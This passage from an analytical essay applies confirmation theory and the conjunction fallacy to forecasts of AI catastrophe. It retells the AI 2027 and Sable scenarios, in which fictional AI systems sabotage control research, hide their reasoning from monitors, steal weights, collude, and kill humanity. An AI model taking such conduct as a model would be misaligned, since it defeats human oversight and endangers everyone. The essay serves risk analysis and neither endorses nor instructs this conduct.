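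Condition 1 is essential. If the evidence instead has a probability of 0.4 given another kind of catastrophe, it raises "catastrophe" from 5% to 10.4% and "catastrophe caused by AI" from 1% to 2.8%. "Catastrophe" then gets more support on d and Z, while "catastrophe caused by AI" gets more on r and l. The theorem doesn't cover this case, so predicting which claim people will prefer requires assuming a measure. The urn experiment doesn't settle which one to assume, because Z and the likelihood ratio, which disagree in this case, matched people's judgements about equally well in the experiment.

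### Is it still a mistake?

Tversky and Kahneman considered a similar idea in 1983, that people report how probable the description would be if the claim were true, rather than how probable the claim is given the description. *Popper's falsification and corroboration from the statistical perspectives* (2020) takes this view and concludes that people who choose the feminist bank teller are still behaving rationally, because they are deciding by likelihood.

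Tversky and Kahneman rejected the idea because of a problem about tennis. In October 1980 they asked 93 people to suppose that Björn Borg, who had just won his fifth Wimbledon title, would reach the next year's final. Of these, 72% thought he was more likely to lose the first set but win the match than to lose the first set. Tversky and Kahneman argued that it makes no sense to ask for the probability that Borg reaches the final given its outcome. But the relevant evidence could be his earlier victories. Those victories make it less probable that he will lose the first set, and more probable that he will recover if he does, so both conditions of the theorem hold.

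The tennis example thus does not refute the idea that people respond to support, but that idea does not make their answers correct. Crupi and colleagues still regard the answers as fallacious, because the question was about probability. It is a mistake to judge the conjunction more probable, because a bet that Linda is a feminist bank teller loses if she is a bank teller but not a feminist, and never wins when a bet that she is a bank teller would lose.

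### The violinist's umbrella

The claim that Linda is a feminist is both probable and well supported by her description, so the original problem can't show whether probability or support causes the fallacy. Several rival explanations rely on probability. One is that people average the probabilities of the parts, so adding a probable claim to an improbable one raises their estimate for the conjunction. Another, from Costello and Watts's *Surprisingly Rational* (2012), is that people follow probability theory but make random errors. When the added claim is more probable, the conjunction is closer in probability to the original claim, so an error can more easily reverse their order. Both explanations predict more fallacies when the added claim is more probable.

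Tentori, Crupi and Russo (2013), in *On the determinants of the conjunction fallacy*, ran four studies to separate probability from support. In one scenario, a person called O. has a degree in violin performance. Participants chose the most probable of three claims:

- O. is an expert mountaineer.
- O. is an expert mountaineer and gives music lessons.
- O. is an expert mountaineer and owns an umbrella.

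Most participants judged the umbrella more probable than the music lessons, since nearly everyone owns an umbrella, but thought the violin degree gave more support to the lessons. In their fallacious answers, participants chose the music lessons 83% of the time and the umbrella 17% of the time. In another scenario, the first claim was that M. is Swiss, and the added claims were that M. can ski and has a driving licence. Participants thought the licence more probable, but they chose skiing in 79% of their fallacious answers.

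These results are the opposite of what averaging or random error predicts. Crupi and Tentori (2016), in *Noisy Probability Judgment, the Conjunction Fallacy, and Rationality*, also cite recent experiments against the random-error account. They add that even if random error did explain the fallacy, people's judgements would still be systematically biased.

An earlier critic had tested the theorem's conditions directly in three experiments. In the first, the conditions seemed to contribute to the fallacy, but people also committed it when the conditions did not hold. In the other two, people rarely committed the fallacy even though the conditions were met, which suggested that the conditions had a weak influence at best. Defenders of the account replied with new data and argued that the results, properly interpreted, did not count against it. That people commit the fallacy without the conditions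 is only weak evidence against the account, since a fallacy can have more than one cause. The other two experiments matter more because they imply that something besides support affects whether people make the mistake.

One such factor is how well the parts fit together. Tversky and Kahneman described a man called Bill as unimaginative and lifeless. Their participants did not think it especially probable that he "is bored by music and plays jazz for a hobby", although being bored by music suited him well. The 2013 version of the confirmation account allows for this by predicting more fallacies when the evidence supports the added claim, the original claim supports the added claim, and the evidence counts against the original claim.

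### Relevance as a rival explanation

One weakness of the violinist scenario is that music lessons are an obvious thing to mention about a violinist and an umbrella is not. Chung, Dorst and colleagues (2025), in *The conjunction fallacy*, point out that the well-supported additions in the 2013 studies were also the ones that fitted the topic of conversation. Participants might have avoided the umbrella because it seemed off topic.

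Chung and colleagues tested this in two experiments that made the added claim relevant without changing its probability or how well the evidence supported it. More people then committed the fallacy. Relevance therefore has its own effect, and the gap between 83% and 17% probably exaggerates the effect of support. The experiments don't show that support has no effect, because they held it fixed.

Conversational inference is unlikely to be the whole explanation either. Ludwin-Peery, Bramley and colleagues showed 60 people videos of physical scenes and asked how likely certain events were to happen next. Participants consistently rated two events together as more likely than one of them alone, even though they had no character sketch from which to guess what the experimenter had in mind.

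Fisk, Marshall and colleagues (2023) pose a more direct challenge in *An evaluation of the role of inductive confirmation*. They gave 80 students and university staff five scenarios, including Linda and the violinist. For each, participants estimated the probability of the original claim, the added claim and their conjunction, then rated how strongly the relevant facts supported each claim. People who saw more support for the added claim also gave it a higher probability. But they were not significantly more likely to commit the fallacy, and they did not give the conjunction a significantly higher probability.

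If people reported support instead of probability, those who saw the most support should have made the most mistakes. However, Fisk and colleagues had chosen every added claim because something in the scenario supported it, so their study compared strong support with weaker support. The 2013 studies compared added claims that the evidence supported with ones it barely affected. The two sets of results are compatible if moderate support is enough to produce the fallacy and more makes little difference. The 2013 model would still need to change, because in it the risk of the fallacy grows with the degree of support.

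### Evidence for a combination but against each part

The 2008 theorem covers cases where the evidence supports the added claim. Atkinson, Peijnenburg and Kuipers (2009) proved in *How to Confirm the Conjunction of Disconfirmed Hypotheses* that evidence can lower the probability of each of two claims and still raise the probability that both are true.

Suppose that Ann and Ben have been invited to 100 parties. Both went to 36, only Ann went to 18, only Ben went to 18, and neither went to 28. For 36 of the 100 parties they had one car between them, so they went together or not at all, and they went to 18 of those 36.

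| | All 100 parties | The 36 with a shared car |
|---|---|---|
| Ann went | 54% | 50% |
| Ben went | 54% | 50% |
| Both went | 36% | 50% |

Learning that Ann and Ben had to share a car makes it less probable that Ann went and less probable that Ben went, but more probable that both did. This is because sharing a car rules out the cases in which only one of them went. The result holds on any measure of support that is positive when a probability rises and negative when it falls.

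Tentori describes a study in which 82 experienced internists read about a man with chronic anaemia and normal-sized red blood cells. Thalassaemia trait, an inherited condition, usually makes the cells small, and alcoholism usually makes them large. Normal cells are therefore evidence against each condition, but they support having both, because the two effects can cancel out. Of the internists, 68% ranked the combination as more probable than thalassaemia trait, 60% ranked it as more probable than alcoholism, and 49% made both mistakes.

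This is some of the best evidence for the confirmation account. The list of options also included each condition without the other, so the doctors had little reason to read "alcoholism" as "alcoholism only". Relevance does not easily explain the result either, since each condition is obviously relevant to a doctor considering the causes of anaemia. The doctors might instead have preferred the combination because it best explained the blood test, but here the best explanation is also the claim that the test supports.

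Another study suggests that the confusion extends beyond conjunctions. Tentori and two colleagues asked 200 students at University College London whether, for example, they could ski, owned a games console or liked cigars. From the answers they calculated the true probability that, say, a male student had a driving licence, and how much learning that a student was male changed the probability that the student had one. Other students from the university then judged 56 such cases twice, seven to ten days apart. They judged how much a fact supported a claim more accurately and consistently than they judged how probable the claim was. Their judgements of support also predicted whether they would put the probability too high or too low.

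Tentori suggests that people often judge how probable a claim is by how strongly the evidence supports it. This usually does little harm, because strongly supported claims are often probable as well. It fails when the claim's prior probability is very low, as when someone tests positive for a rare condition.

The evidence as a whole makes it likely that confusing support with probability is one cause of the conjunction fallacy. It does not show that Tentori, Crupi and Russo were right to conclude in 2013 that this is the main cause, because relevance affected their results and Fisk and colleagues did not find the expected relation with the degree of support.

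### Causes, motives and forecasts

The Istanbul forecasters had no description like Linda's, so the 2008 theorem does not directly apply to them. Their question joined a cause to its effect. Tversky and Kahneman studied this kind of conjunction by asking 115 students about Mr. F., a man picked at random from a health survey. 58% thought he was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than to have had a heart attack. When the person over 55 was a different man, Mr. G., the rate fell to 29%. Both versions combined a heart attack with being over 55, so the connection between age and heart attacks must have caused much of the error.

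Adding a motive has the same effect. In another problem, the police were investigating a businessman with a conviction for smuggling. In one group, 23% of participants thought it more likely that he had killed one of his employees than that he was a drug addict. The figure was 50% in a second group, for whom the first possibility was that he had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police.

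Tentori and her co-authors extend their account to such cases by counting the support that one part of a conjunction gives the other. A heart attack is evidence that a man is over 55, and a break in diplomatic relations would be evidence that something like an invasion had happened. Tversky and Kahneman instead suggested that people find it natural to ask how probable the effect would be if the cause occurred, and that the answer influences their estimate of the probability that both will occur. Someone who thinks that an invasion of Poland would very probably end diplomatic relations may then overestimate the probability of both, because they don't allow enough for how unlikely an invasion is.

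The Istanbul results fit both explanations, as well as the possibility that the first group had not thought of Poland. All three would make a forecast that includes a cause seem more probable than the same forecast without it, and all three could affect how people judge stories of an AI takeover. But the remedies differ: a forecaster who has overlooked a cause needs to hear more scenarios, while one who confuses the probability of the effect given the cause with the probability that both happen needs to estimate how likely the cause is.

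## Detailed AI takeover scenarios

A detailed story about how AI could take over can't be more probable than the bare claim that it will, though it may be more convincing. The two best-known stories came out in 2025. Their writers expect many of the details to be wrong, but think the general outcome is much easier to predict than the path to it. Some critics reply that an outcome with so many requirements must be unlikely. Defenders answer that almost anything looks unlikely if you divide it into enough steps.

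### Two stories

*AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander, follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain that uses its AI systems to speed up AI research. Early in 2027, China steals the weights of OpenBrain's best model (the numbers that make it work), and the race between the United States and China tightens. By the autumn, OpenBrain depends on Agent-4, a system with its own goals that secretly sabotages research into controlling it. Safety researchers notice warning signs, a whistleblower leaks their memo to the *New York Times*, and a committee of company and government representatives must decide whether to keep using the system.

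In one ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, and Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, whose only goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 wins trust through ordinary lobbying and very good advice, until officials almost always do what it recommends. In 2028 it directs the building of factories and robots and makes a secret bargain with its Chinese counterpart. In 2030, when machines can keep everything running without people, it kills nearly everyone with a bioweapon. In the other ending, OpenBrain slows down for a few months and moves to a safer design, and people stay in control.

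The other story fills the middle part of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to SuperSummary's study guide, a company called Galvanic runs its new model, Sable, on 200,000 processors for 16 hours to solve hard mathematical problems. Overnight, Sable's reasoning changes into a form that Galvanic's monitors can't follow. Sable also arranges its thoughts so that the next round of training will strengthen its plans in later versions. After Galvanic releases the model, copies of it coordinate, steal Sable's weights, and gather money and computing power. Sable then arranges the design of a virus that causes twelve kinds of cancer. A tenth of the world's population dies within six months, and the survivors hand more and more work to AI. Three years after leaving the laboratory, Sable learns to improve itself without changing its goals and becomes a superintelligence,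 and everyone still alive dies.

### What the authors claim

*AI 2027* presents its scenario as a best guess, but only "one of many possible futures". When it was published, its authors thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AGI to arrive, though their median estimates were somewhat later. They say their forecasts are much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than after it. They also thought that progress from AI that automates most of a research engineer's job to AI that surpasses all humans at everything might be about five times faster or slower than in the scenario.

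Lifland told the podcast AXRP, in *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the AI 2027 team wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. They tried to write what they thought most likely on large questions such as timing, misalignment and government involvement, and forced themselves to be specific about things they could not predict. In the story, the AI systems come to value power, knowledge and other things useful for almost any goal as ends in themselves. Lifland recalled giving this hypothesis a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. But he considers the deaths "overdetermined" once everyone defers to misaligned systems that run everything, since the bioweapon is only one of many methods that would work. This claim is conditional, so it leaves open how likely such systems are to end up in charge.

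He also described a problem with choosing the most likely event at every point. Suppose something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always picks the likelier option will describe five years in which nothing extraordinary happens, but the probability of five such years is only about 16%. A realistic story therefore needs some improbable events, even though critics can fairly say that each one probably won't happen.

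Yudkowsky and Soares separate the path from the outcome more sharply. In *Resources for Part II*, on the book's website, they write that their scenario "isn't a prediction", because combining even a few choices that each seem plausible makes the whole path very improbable. In the book, they predict only the ending. They compare humanity to a person playing chess against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human. The person can't predict Stockfish's moves but can predict that it will win.

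Yudkowsky and Soares chose a slower path for Sable partly so that readers could follow the story. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, they mention a much shorter route that they find entirely plausible, in which Galvanic simply tells Sable to improve itself and it quickly becomes superintelligent. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, they add that a true account of the future would be full of strange details and would seem *less* plausible than theirs. They say that their case rests on the arguments in the first part of the book, which the story only illustrates.

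The chess comparison shows that an outcome can be predictable when the path is not, but not that an AI takeover is such an outcome. People know that Stockfish will win because it has beaten strong players many times under fixed rules, but there is no such record for superintelligences. Confidence in an AI takeover therefore has to come from the earlier arguments that a superintelligence would have goals in conflict with ours and the ability to pursue them.

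Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that ten or a hundred stories ending in ruin would be more convincing than one. But stories by people who expect ruin are not a random sample of futures, just as shocking transcripts are not a random sample of AI behaviour. Many such stories would be evidence only if people who tried equally hard to write stories of survival kept failing. Yudkowsky and Soares invite readers to try, and report that optimistic stories tend to make AI unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically weak, but their opponents dispute that such AI is unrealistic.

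The *AI 2027* team has slightly better evidence of this kind. Lifland says they tried for some time to write a good ending that did not depend on solving alignment within two or three months, and could not find one that seemed realistic. They were more likely to fail if survival is hard than if it is easy. But they were also fairly likely to fail if their shared assumptions about the race with China are too gloomy, so the likelihood ratio is modest.

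Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu object in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the book gives one of its three parts to the Sable story and relies on parables elsewhere, without stating its premises clearly. This is a fair complaint about how the book persuades, because a reader who finishes the story more worried should be able to say which argument caused the change.

### The arithmetic of added detail

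An example with invented numbers shows what evidence does to a takeover and to a detailed story about one. Someone gives an AI takeover a probability of 10%. They then learn something that has a probability of 0.8 if a takeover will happen and 0.2 if it won't. The overall probability of this evidence is

0.10 × 0.8 + 0.90 × 0.2 = 0.26,

so the probability of a takeover rises to 0.08 / 0.26, or 30.8%.

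The story adds details, such as who steals which model and how the committee votes. Suppose these have a 10% chance of all being right if a takeover happens, and the evidence doesn't affect that chance. The 10% is generous, since even ten details that each have an 80% chance, given the earlier ones, have only an 11% chance of all being right. The evidence therefore raises the story's probability from 1% to 3.1%.

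| | Takeover | Takeover as in the story |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 10% | 1% |
| Posterior | 30.8% | 3.1% |
| Difference, in percentage points | +20.8 | +2.1 |
| Posterior / prior | 3.08 | 3.08 |
| Likelihood ratio | 4 | 3.14 |

As with the ace of spades, adding claims that the evidence doesn't bear on leaves the ratio unchanged but lowers the difference and the likelihood ratio.

The evidence supports the detailed story on every one of these measures. It fits the story and has tripled its probability. But the details are no better established than before, because if a takeover happens, the chance that they are right is still 10%. The probability of a takeover that does not follow the story has also risen, from 9% to 27.7%, and is still nine times the probability of the story.

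Some details do affect the probability of a takeover. One is what Galvanic calls a parallel scaling law: Sable becomes much more capable when it runs on more machines at once. In *Book Review*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander objects that this is an unjustified extra assumption. He expects many competing systems to improve gradually over several years, whereas the assumption leads to a single system that suddenly becomes dangerous. If such a leap has a probability of 5%, and a takeover would follow it 60% of the time, takeovers of this kind have a probability of only 3%. A reader who grants the leap may find everything after it convincing and forget the 5%, which is the mistake that Tversky and Kahneman suspected in forecasts about Poland.

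Replacing a detail in a story can show whether the story needs it. The video channel AI in Context retold Sable's story with a system closer to today's, one that reasons in words, runs as many separate copies and retrains itself. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that a risky scenario may not require major breakthroughs in design. The retelling shows that the plot doesn't need parallel scaling. It doesn't answer Alexander's point about probability, since rivals and early failures might still give people more chances to stop a system that improves gradually.

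### "The scenario is coming true"

*AI 2027* gives dates and numbers, so people can compare it with events. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as in the story. By July, with more data, they put it at about 75%.

The group's view of the pace of AI progress changed sharply in November. The research organisation METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, a level reached five months earlier than in the story. Less than three months before, the probability of such a large speed-up by November was below 4% under even their most aggressive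 model.

All the forecasters in the group now think an AI system able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that systems better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. These forecasts are about what AI will be able to do, and they do not establish how often such systems would take over. As in Garrett Baker's example, earlier arrival can raise the probability of a takeover by a fixed date without being evidence that such AI is dangerous. Lifland and colleagues also think companies are not on track to align such a system, but they need separate evidence for this.

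*AI 2027* has two endings, one in which everyone dies and one in which people keep control, and they share every event up to the committee's vote. If all those events happened, they would not be evidence for one ending over the other, because both entail them and the likelihood ratio between the endings is therefore 1. The events could still raise the probability of a takeover by ruling out other futures, such as one where AI progress stalls.

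A single event can support the core of a story and count against one of its details. Galvanic's problems for Sable include the Riemann hypothesis, long the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. In November 2026 the AI model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved it (Mowshowitz 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). Yudkowsky observed that for three decades people had named this problem in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. The proof is therefore better evidence than the solution of a problem chosen afterwards because AI had found it easy. A week earlier, forecasters had expected a proof around 2035.

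The proof supports the claim that AI abilities are growing very fast, which both stories need. It has no obvious bearing on engineered viruses or stolen weights. In the book, Sable *could* prove the Riemann hypothesis but chooses not to because that would attract attention. One would expect a published proof from a system that does not hide its abilities in this way. In the invented example, if the evidence also halved the chance of the details given a takeover, from 10% to 5%, the complete story would still rise from 1% to 1.5%. Someone could then say that the story had become more probable, even though its details had become harder to believe.

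### The multiple-stage fallacy

Sceptics often list the steps that a takeover requires, give each a probability and multiply. Five steps at 50% each give about 3%. Yudkowsky calls the misuse of this method the *multiple-stage fallacy*.

The multiplication itself is correct if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. People tend to forget how much that assumption should change their minds. If AI systems have become powerful and misaligned, and have escaped their developers' control, the world is probably one in which safety is hard and institutions react badly. The next failure is then more probable than it would be on an average day. With conditional probabilities of 50%, 70%, 80%, 85% and 90%, the same five steps give

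0.50 × 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.21,

or seven times as much.

Carlsmith's 5% estimate is the product of six probabilities, each conditional on the ones before it. He assigned 65% to advanced AI being developed by 2070, 80% to there being strong incentives to build it, and 40% to aligned systems being much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive. He then assigned 65% to some of these systems seeking power in highly damaging ways, 40% to this growing into the disempowerment of humanity, and 95% to that being an existential catastrophe. The result is sensitive to small changes in these figures. Raising the first five to 80%, 90%, 60%, 80% and 60% gives about 20%.

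The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog made a similar calculation in his review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Max Harms reproduces the calculation's five stages, each a way things might turn out well, in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*.

| What might prevent catastrophe | Chance that it does, if nothing earlier has | Chance that the danger remains |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
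| Ordinary training makes them safe enough | 70% | 27% |
| Better alignment methods solve the problem | 70% | 8.1% |
| Near misses lead people to shut dangerous AI down | 60% | 3.2% |
| Even advanced AI can't defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

Bentham's Bulldog knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and denied committing it. He wrote that his figures are explicitly conditional and that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply. He contrasted his argument with the statistician Nate Silver's staged argument against Donald Trump winning the Republican nomination. He reasoned that a candidate who has survived three stages will probably survive the rest, but saw no comparable guarantee that AI would kill everyone just because it was misaligned and nobody had received a warning.

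Harms replied that the review called its figures conditional but they weren't. In Yudkowsky's account, people go wrong by adjusting too little for the assumption that earlier stages have happened, by overlooking other ways to reach the same outcome, and by choosing middling probabilities, which drive the product of any long list towards zero. Harms found all three faults in the review. He objected especially to its advice to take "the outside view on each step", which means judging a step by general experience instead of by its details. Someone could use the same advice to argue for doom. To survive a century of superintelligence, people must survive each of its hundred years, and even a 99% chance of surviving each year leaves a 63% chance that everyone dies.

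The table gives some support to his charge about adjusting too little. Bentham's Bulldog gives better alignment methods the same 70% chance of success as ordinary training, even though they matter only if ordinary training has failed. Such a failure suggests that alignment is harder, or developers more careless, than he expected. If we keep his first two figures but lower the other three to 40%, 40% and 10%, the risk rises from 2.6% to 8.7%.

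However, anyone who accepts his first two figures must put the risk from this route at 27% or less, whatever probabilities they give the later stages. Most of his disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares is therefore about whether ordinary training will make AI safe enough. Harms thinks that no existing system is aligned and that today's models only look friendly because they are too weak to do real harm. Anyone Harms convinces will have a much higher estimate, but because of his argument about training, not because multiplying the probabilities is a fallacy.

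The missing routes he lists also raise the total. People might use an obedient superintelligence to commit an atrocity, one hostile system might threaten everyone with an unstoppable weapon, or humans might gradually lose influence to AI without any dramatic seizure of power. Bentham's Bulldog had considered misuse separately and given it 8%, about three times the 2.6% in his table. The 2.6% therefore covers only one kind of catastrophe, and he still thought people should do a lot more to prevent AI catastrophe.

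The stages are still useful to someone who doubts that catastrophe is nearly certain. For five necessary stages to give a 98% probability of catastrophe, their conditional probabilities must average about 99.6%. A person that confident should be able to explain why each possible way of avoiding catastrophe would almost certainly fail.

### Does doom need everything to go wrong?

An argument is *conjunctive* if its conclusion requires several things to be true together, and *disjunctive* if any one of several things would be enough. If a takeover requires A, B and C, then the argument that it will happen is conjunctive, and the argument that it won't is disjunctive, because only one of A, B and C has to be false.

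Richard Hanania uses the disjunctive form for safety. Hanania, in *AI Doomerism as Science Fiction*, argues that sceptics need only one of their objections to be correct. He lists eight, with probabilities that he admits he made up:

- intelligence has steeply diminishing returns (25%)
- alignment is fairly trivial (30%)
- AI seeks power only if someone programs it to (25%)
- AI will be benevolent (10%)
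- AI will find it useful to negotiate with people (10%)
- AI systems will keep one another in check (10%)
- AI research will stagnate indefinitely (35%)
- "intelligence" is a mistaken concept (35%)

The chance that all eight are false is 12%, so he concludes that there is an 88% chance that the doomers are wrong.

This calculation works only if the objections are independent. Hanania notes that the objection about programming in a desire for power may be part of the one about trivial alignment, and that the objections about diminishing returns and the concept of intelligence are similar. If we count each pair once, at its higher figure, the risk rises from 12% to 22%. He replies that he could divide the arguments further than he could combine them, which would make doom look less likely. But dividing an objection should not make it stronger. If there is a 30% chance that alignment is trivial,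 and it could be trivial in three mutually exclusive ways, the probabilities of those three ways must still add up to 30%.

Each objection also has to be enough to prevent catastrophe by itself. In *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese systems compete with each other but then make a deal at humanity's expense, so the objection that AIs would compete with each other could be true and still not protect people.

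A comment below Hanania's essay reverses his argument, saying that AI could kill everyone in many ways and humanity would have to avoid all of them. Ten independent ways with a 20% chance each would give an 89% chance of doom. Hanania gets the same figure for safety from ten independent objections at 20% each. The two calculations cannot both be right, so neither form of argument can settle the matter without a defence of its numbers.

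Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, gives the best-known version of the case for doom in this form. He puts the probability of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%. He believes the path to survival is narrow, and thinks people misread him as predicting a narrow, unlucky path to disaster. Survival requires a workable strategy for using AGI to keep others from destroying the world, a solution to the technical problem of alignment, and organisations able to handle the technology safely. A serious failure in any of these could be enough for ruin.

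Soares had warned others about the multiple-stage fallacy, so he asked whether he was committing its mirror image. He agreed that his requirements are correlated, because a civilisation competent enough to meet one is more likely to meet the rest. If survival needs three independent successes, each with a 40% chance, the chance of all three is about 6%. But the successes might all depend on human competence. If there is a 25% chance that humanity proves competent, and each success has an 85% chance if it does and a 25% chance if it doesn't, then each still has a 40% chance overall, but the chance of all three is about 17%. Soares concluded that listing more problems could not lower his estimate of survival below the chance that he was wrong about human competence. He thought that chance was small, citing the American government's response to COVID-19.

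Real arguments usually combine both forms. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) calls the claim that AGI could quickly outperform humans disjunctive, because any one of several advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability, would be enough. This makes one requirement of a takeover easier to meet. A takeover also requires that the system's goals conflict with ours and that people fail to stop it, so a strong case for one requirement cannot replace a case for the others.

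Soares and Bentham's Bulldog disagree mainly about how much one success would reduce the risk of catastrophe. Bentham's Bulldog treats good alignment methods as a way to avoid catastrophe. Soares thinks they help only if the organisation that builds AGI uses them properly and nobody else destroys the world with a less carefully built system. People who disagree about P(doom) can check whether this is the reason by naming a success, such as a reliable alignment method, and asking how probable catastrophe would be after it.

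Alexander makes a more modest argument against those who chain assumptions to reach a comfortable conclusion. He thinks it is hard to get below a 5–10% chance of the full nightmare within the next decade using reasonable probabilities, though Bentham's Bulldog and Hanania reach lower figures. If Alexander is right, the risk is worth acting on, but catastrophe is still much less likely than not.

### When detail is useful

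A detailed story is good evidence against the claim that something is impossible. If someone can't imagine how a program without a body could harm anyone, one coherent account of how it might happen is enough to answer them. The account can have a probability of one in a million, provided that each step is possible. It doesn't show that the outcome is likely.

Writing out a scenario can also reveal steps that a general argument skips. In both stories, the AI has to survive after people are gone, so the final killing is delayed until robots can maintain the power supply and the computers. In both, the AI also has an alignment problem of its own. Agent-4 has to make sure that Agent-5 will serve it, and Sable puts off becoming a superintelligence because it might lose its goals in the process. These requirements give people more time and more chances to notice, so anyone who had assumed an instant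 takeover should lower their estimate of the risk. The *AI 2027* team ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play out a scenario, and says that being concrete gave it a much better sense of the strategic landscape.

Detail also makes a forecast easier to test. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, would reach 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. It predicted annual revenue of $18 billion for the leading company, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. Readers can use such results to judge how far to trust the team's forecasts of AI progress. The results provide little evidence about whether Agent-4's goals are realistic, because someone who expected AI to turn out safe could have made the same predictions about software and revenue.

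Stories can also remind forecasters of dangers they have overlooked, but one vivid story may distract them from others. Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) is instead about the different scenarios that could make the transition to AGI go very badly. If the scenarios are mutually exclusive, their probabilities add up, so each new one can raise the total.

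## Evidence that supports some routes to catastrophe and weakens others

Scenarios of AI catastrophe are alternatives to one another as well as to survival, so a finding that makes one more probable often makes another less probable. The overall probability of catastrophe can then rise, fall or stay the same. Calling such a finding "evidence for AI risk" is ambiguous unless the writer specifies which risk.

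AI companies already sort their evidence by pathway. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) treats misuse by people, through weapons, hacking or manipulation, separately from loss of control over the model. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) lists narrower pathways by which a model with bad goals could do catastrophic harm, such as hiding backdoors in code or poisoning the training data of later models. A test of whether a model will help a novice make a pathogen is highly relevant to misuse but almost irrelevant to backdoors.

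### One finding and three pathways

Suppose someone's P(doom) is 10%, and they think that at most one of three kinds of catastrophe will happen. They give 4% to deliberate power-seeking by AI systems, 3% to accidents from erratic behaviour and 3% to misuse by people. Researchers then find that AI failures look erratic, with systems going wrong in a different way each time instead of working steadily towards something nobody asked for.

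Suppose a person learns that AI systems behave unreliably and lack steady aims. This finding is to be expected if accidents are the real danger, so the person gives it a probability of 0.8 on that pathway. They give it 0.2 on the power-seeking pathway, because systems that will one day seek power should show steadier aims. They give it 0.4 on the misuse pathway, because unreliable tools are less useful to criminals. If no catastrophe is coming, the finding is about as likely as not.

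| Outcome | Prior | Probability of the finding | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 4% | 0.2 | 0.008 | 1.6% |
| Accidents | 3% | 0.8 | 0.024 | 4.9% |
| Misuse | 3% | 0.4 | 0.012 | 2.4% |
| No catastrophe | 90% | 0.5 | 0.450 | 91.1% |

The products add up to 0.494, the overall probability of the finding. A pathway becomes more probable exactly when the finding was more probable on that pathway than overall. Accidents are the only pathway that meets this condition. The combined probability of the three pathways falls from 10% to 8.9%.

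A newspaper could truthfully report that new evidence has raised the risk of an AI accident by more than half, or that the risk of an AI catastrophe has fallen. The person's P(doom) has moved by only about one percentage point, but their priorities should change a lot, because power-seeking was their largest worry and accidents are now three times as probable as power-seeking.

Whether the finding raises or lowers a person's total P(doom) depends on how they divide it among the three pathways. The finding's average probability across the pathways, weighted by their priors, is 0.44. This is below the 0.5 it has if no catastrophe comes, so P(doom) falls. Someone else might also start at 10%, but give 8% to accidents and 1% to each of the others. For them the average is 0.70, and P(doom) rises to 13.5%. Both people update correctly, even though they start with the same P(doom), agree about all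 four likelihoods, and move in opposite directions.

### Salmon's reversals

If at most one pathway to catastrophe can happen, evidence that makes every pathway more likely must also raise the total probability of catastrophe, because the total is the sum of the pathways' probabilities. When pathways can happen together, the total can fall even though each pathway becomes more likely. The philosopher Wesley Salmon studied such reversals in 1975, using an example Carnap published in 1950 in which ten people play in a chess tournament and each has the same chance of winning. *The Confirmation of Scientific Hypotheses* lists the players.

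| | Local | From out of town |
|---|---|---|
| Juniors | 1 man, 2 women | 2 men |
| Seniors | 2 men | 3 women |

You learn that a woman won. The probability that the winner is from out of town rises from 1/2 to 3/5, since three of the five women are. The probability that the winner is a senior also rises from 1/2 to 3/5. But the probability that the winner is from out of town, a senior, or both falls from 7/10 to 3/5.

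This happens because the three women from out of town are also the three senior women. The news doubles the probability of "a senior from out of town", from 3/10 to 3/5, and rules out the four men who fit only one of the descriptions. Here again, evidence supports a hypothesis but counts against something that follows from it.

The same ten players illustrate two more reversals. If you learn instead that a man won, the probabilities of "local" and "junior" both rise from 1/2 to 3/5, but the probability of "local junior" falls from 3/10 to 1/5. Two pieces of evidence can also each support a hypothesis but count against it together. Learning that a junior won raises the probability of a local winner to 3/5, and so does learning that a man won. If you learn both, only one of the three remaining players is local, so the probability falls to 1/3. Similarly, even if each of several alarming findings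 would raise P(doom) by itself, we have to consider them together before concluding that P(doom) should rise.

In an AI version of the tournament, suppose someone thinks there is a 6% chance of a catastrophic accident and a 6% chance of catastrophic misuse, including a 2% chance of both. Suppose also that each would kill a tenth of humanity, so one does not rule out the other. Research then shows that the two dangers have a common cause, such as companies' habit of releasing systems before testing them properly. The industry will then probably avoid both catastrophes if it tests systems properly before release, and suffer both if it doesn't.

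| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accident only | 4% | 1% |
| Misuse only | 4% | 1% |
| Both | 2% | 6% |
| Neither | 90% | 92% |

The probability of an accident has risen from 6% to 7%, and so has that of misuse. The probability of at least one catastrophe has fallen from 10% to 8%. The arithmetic is

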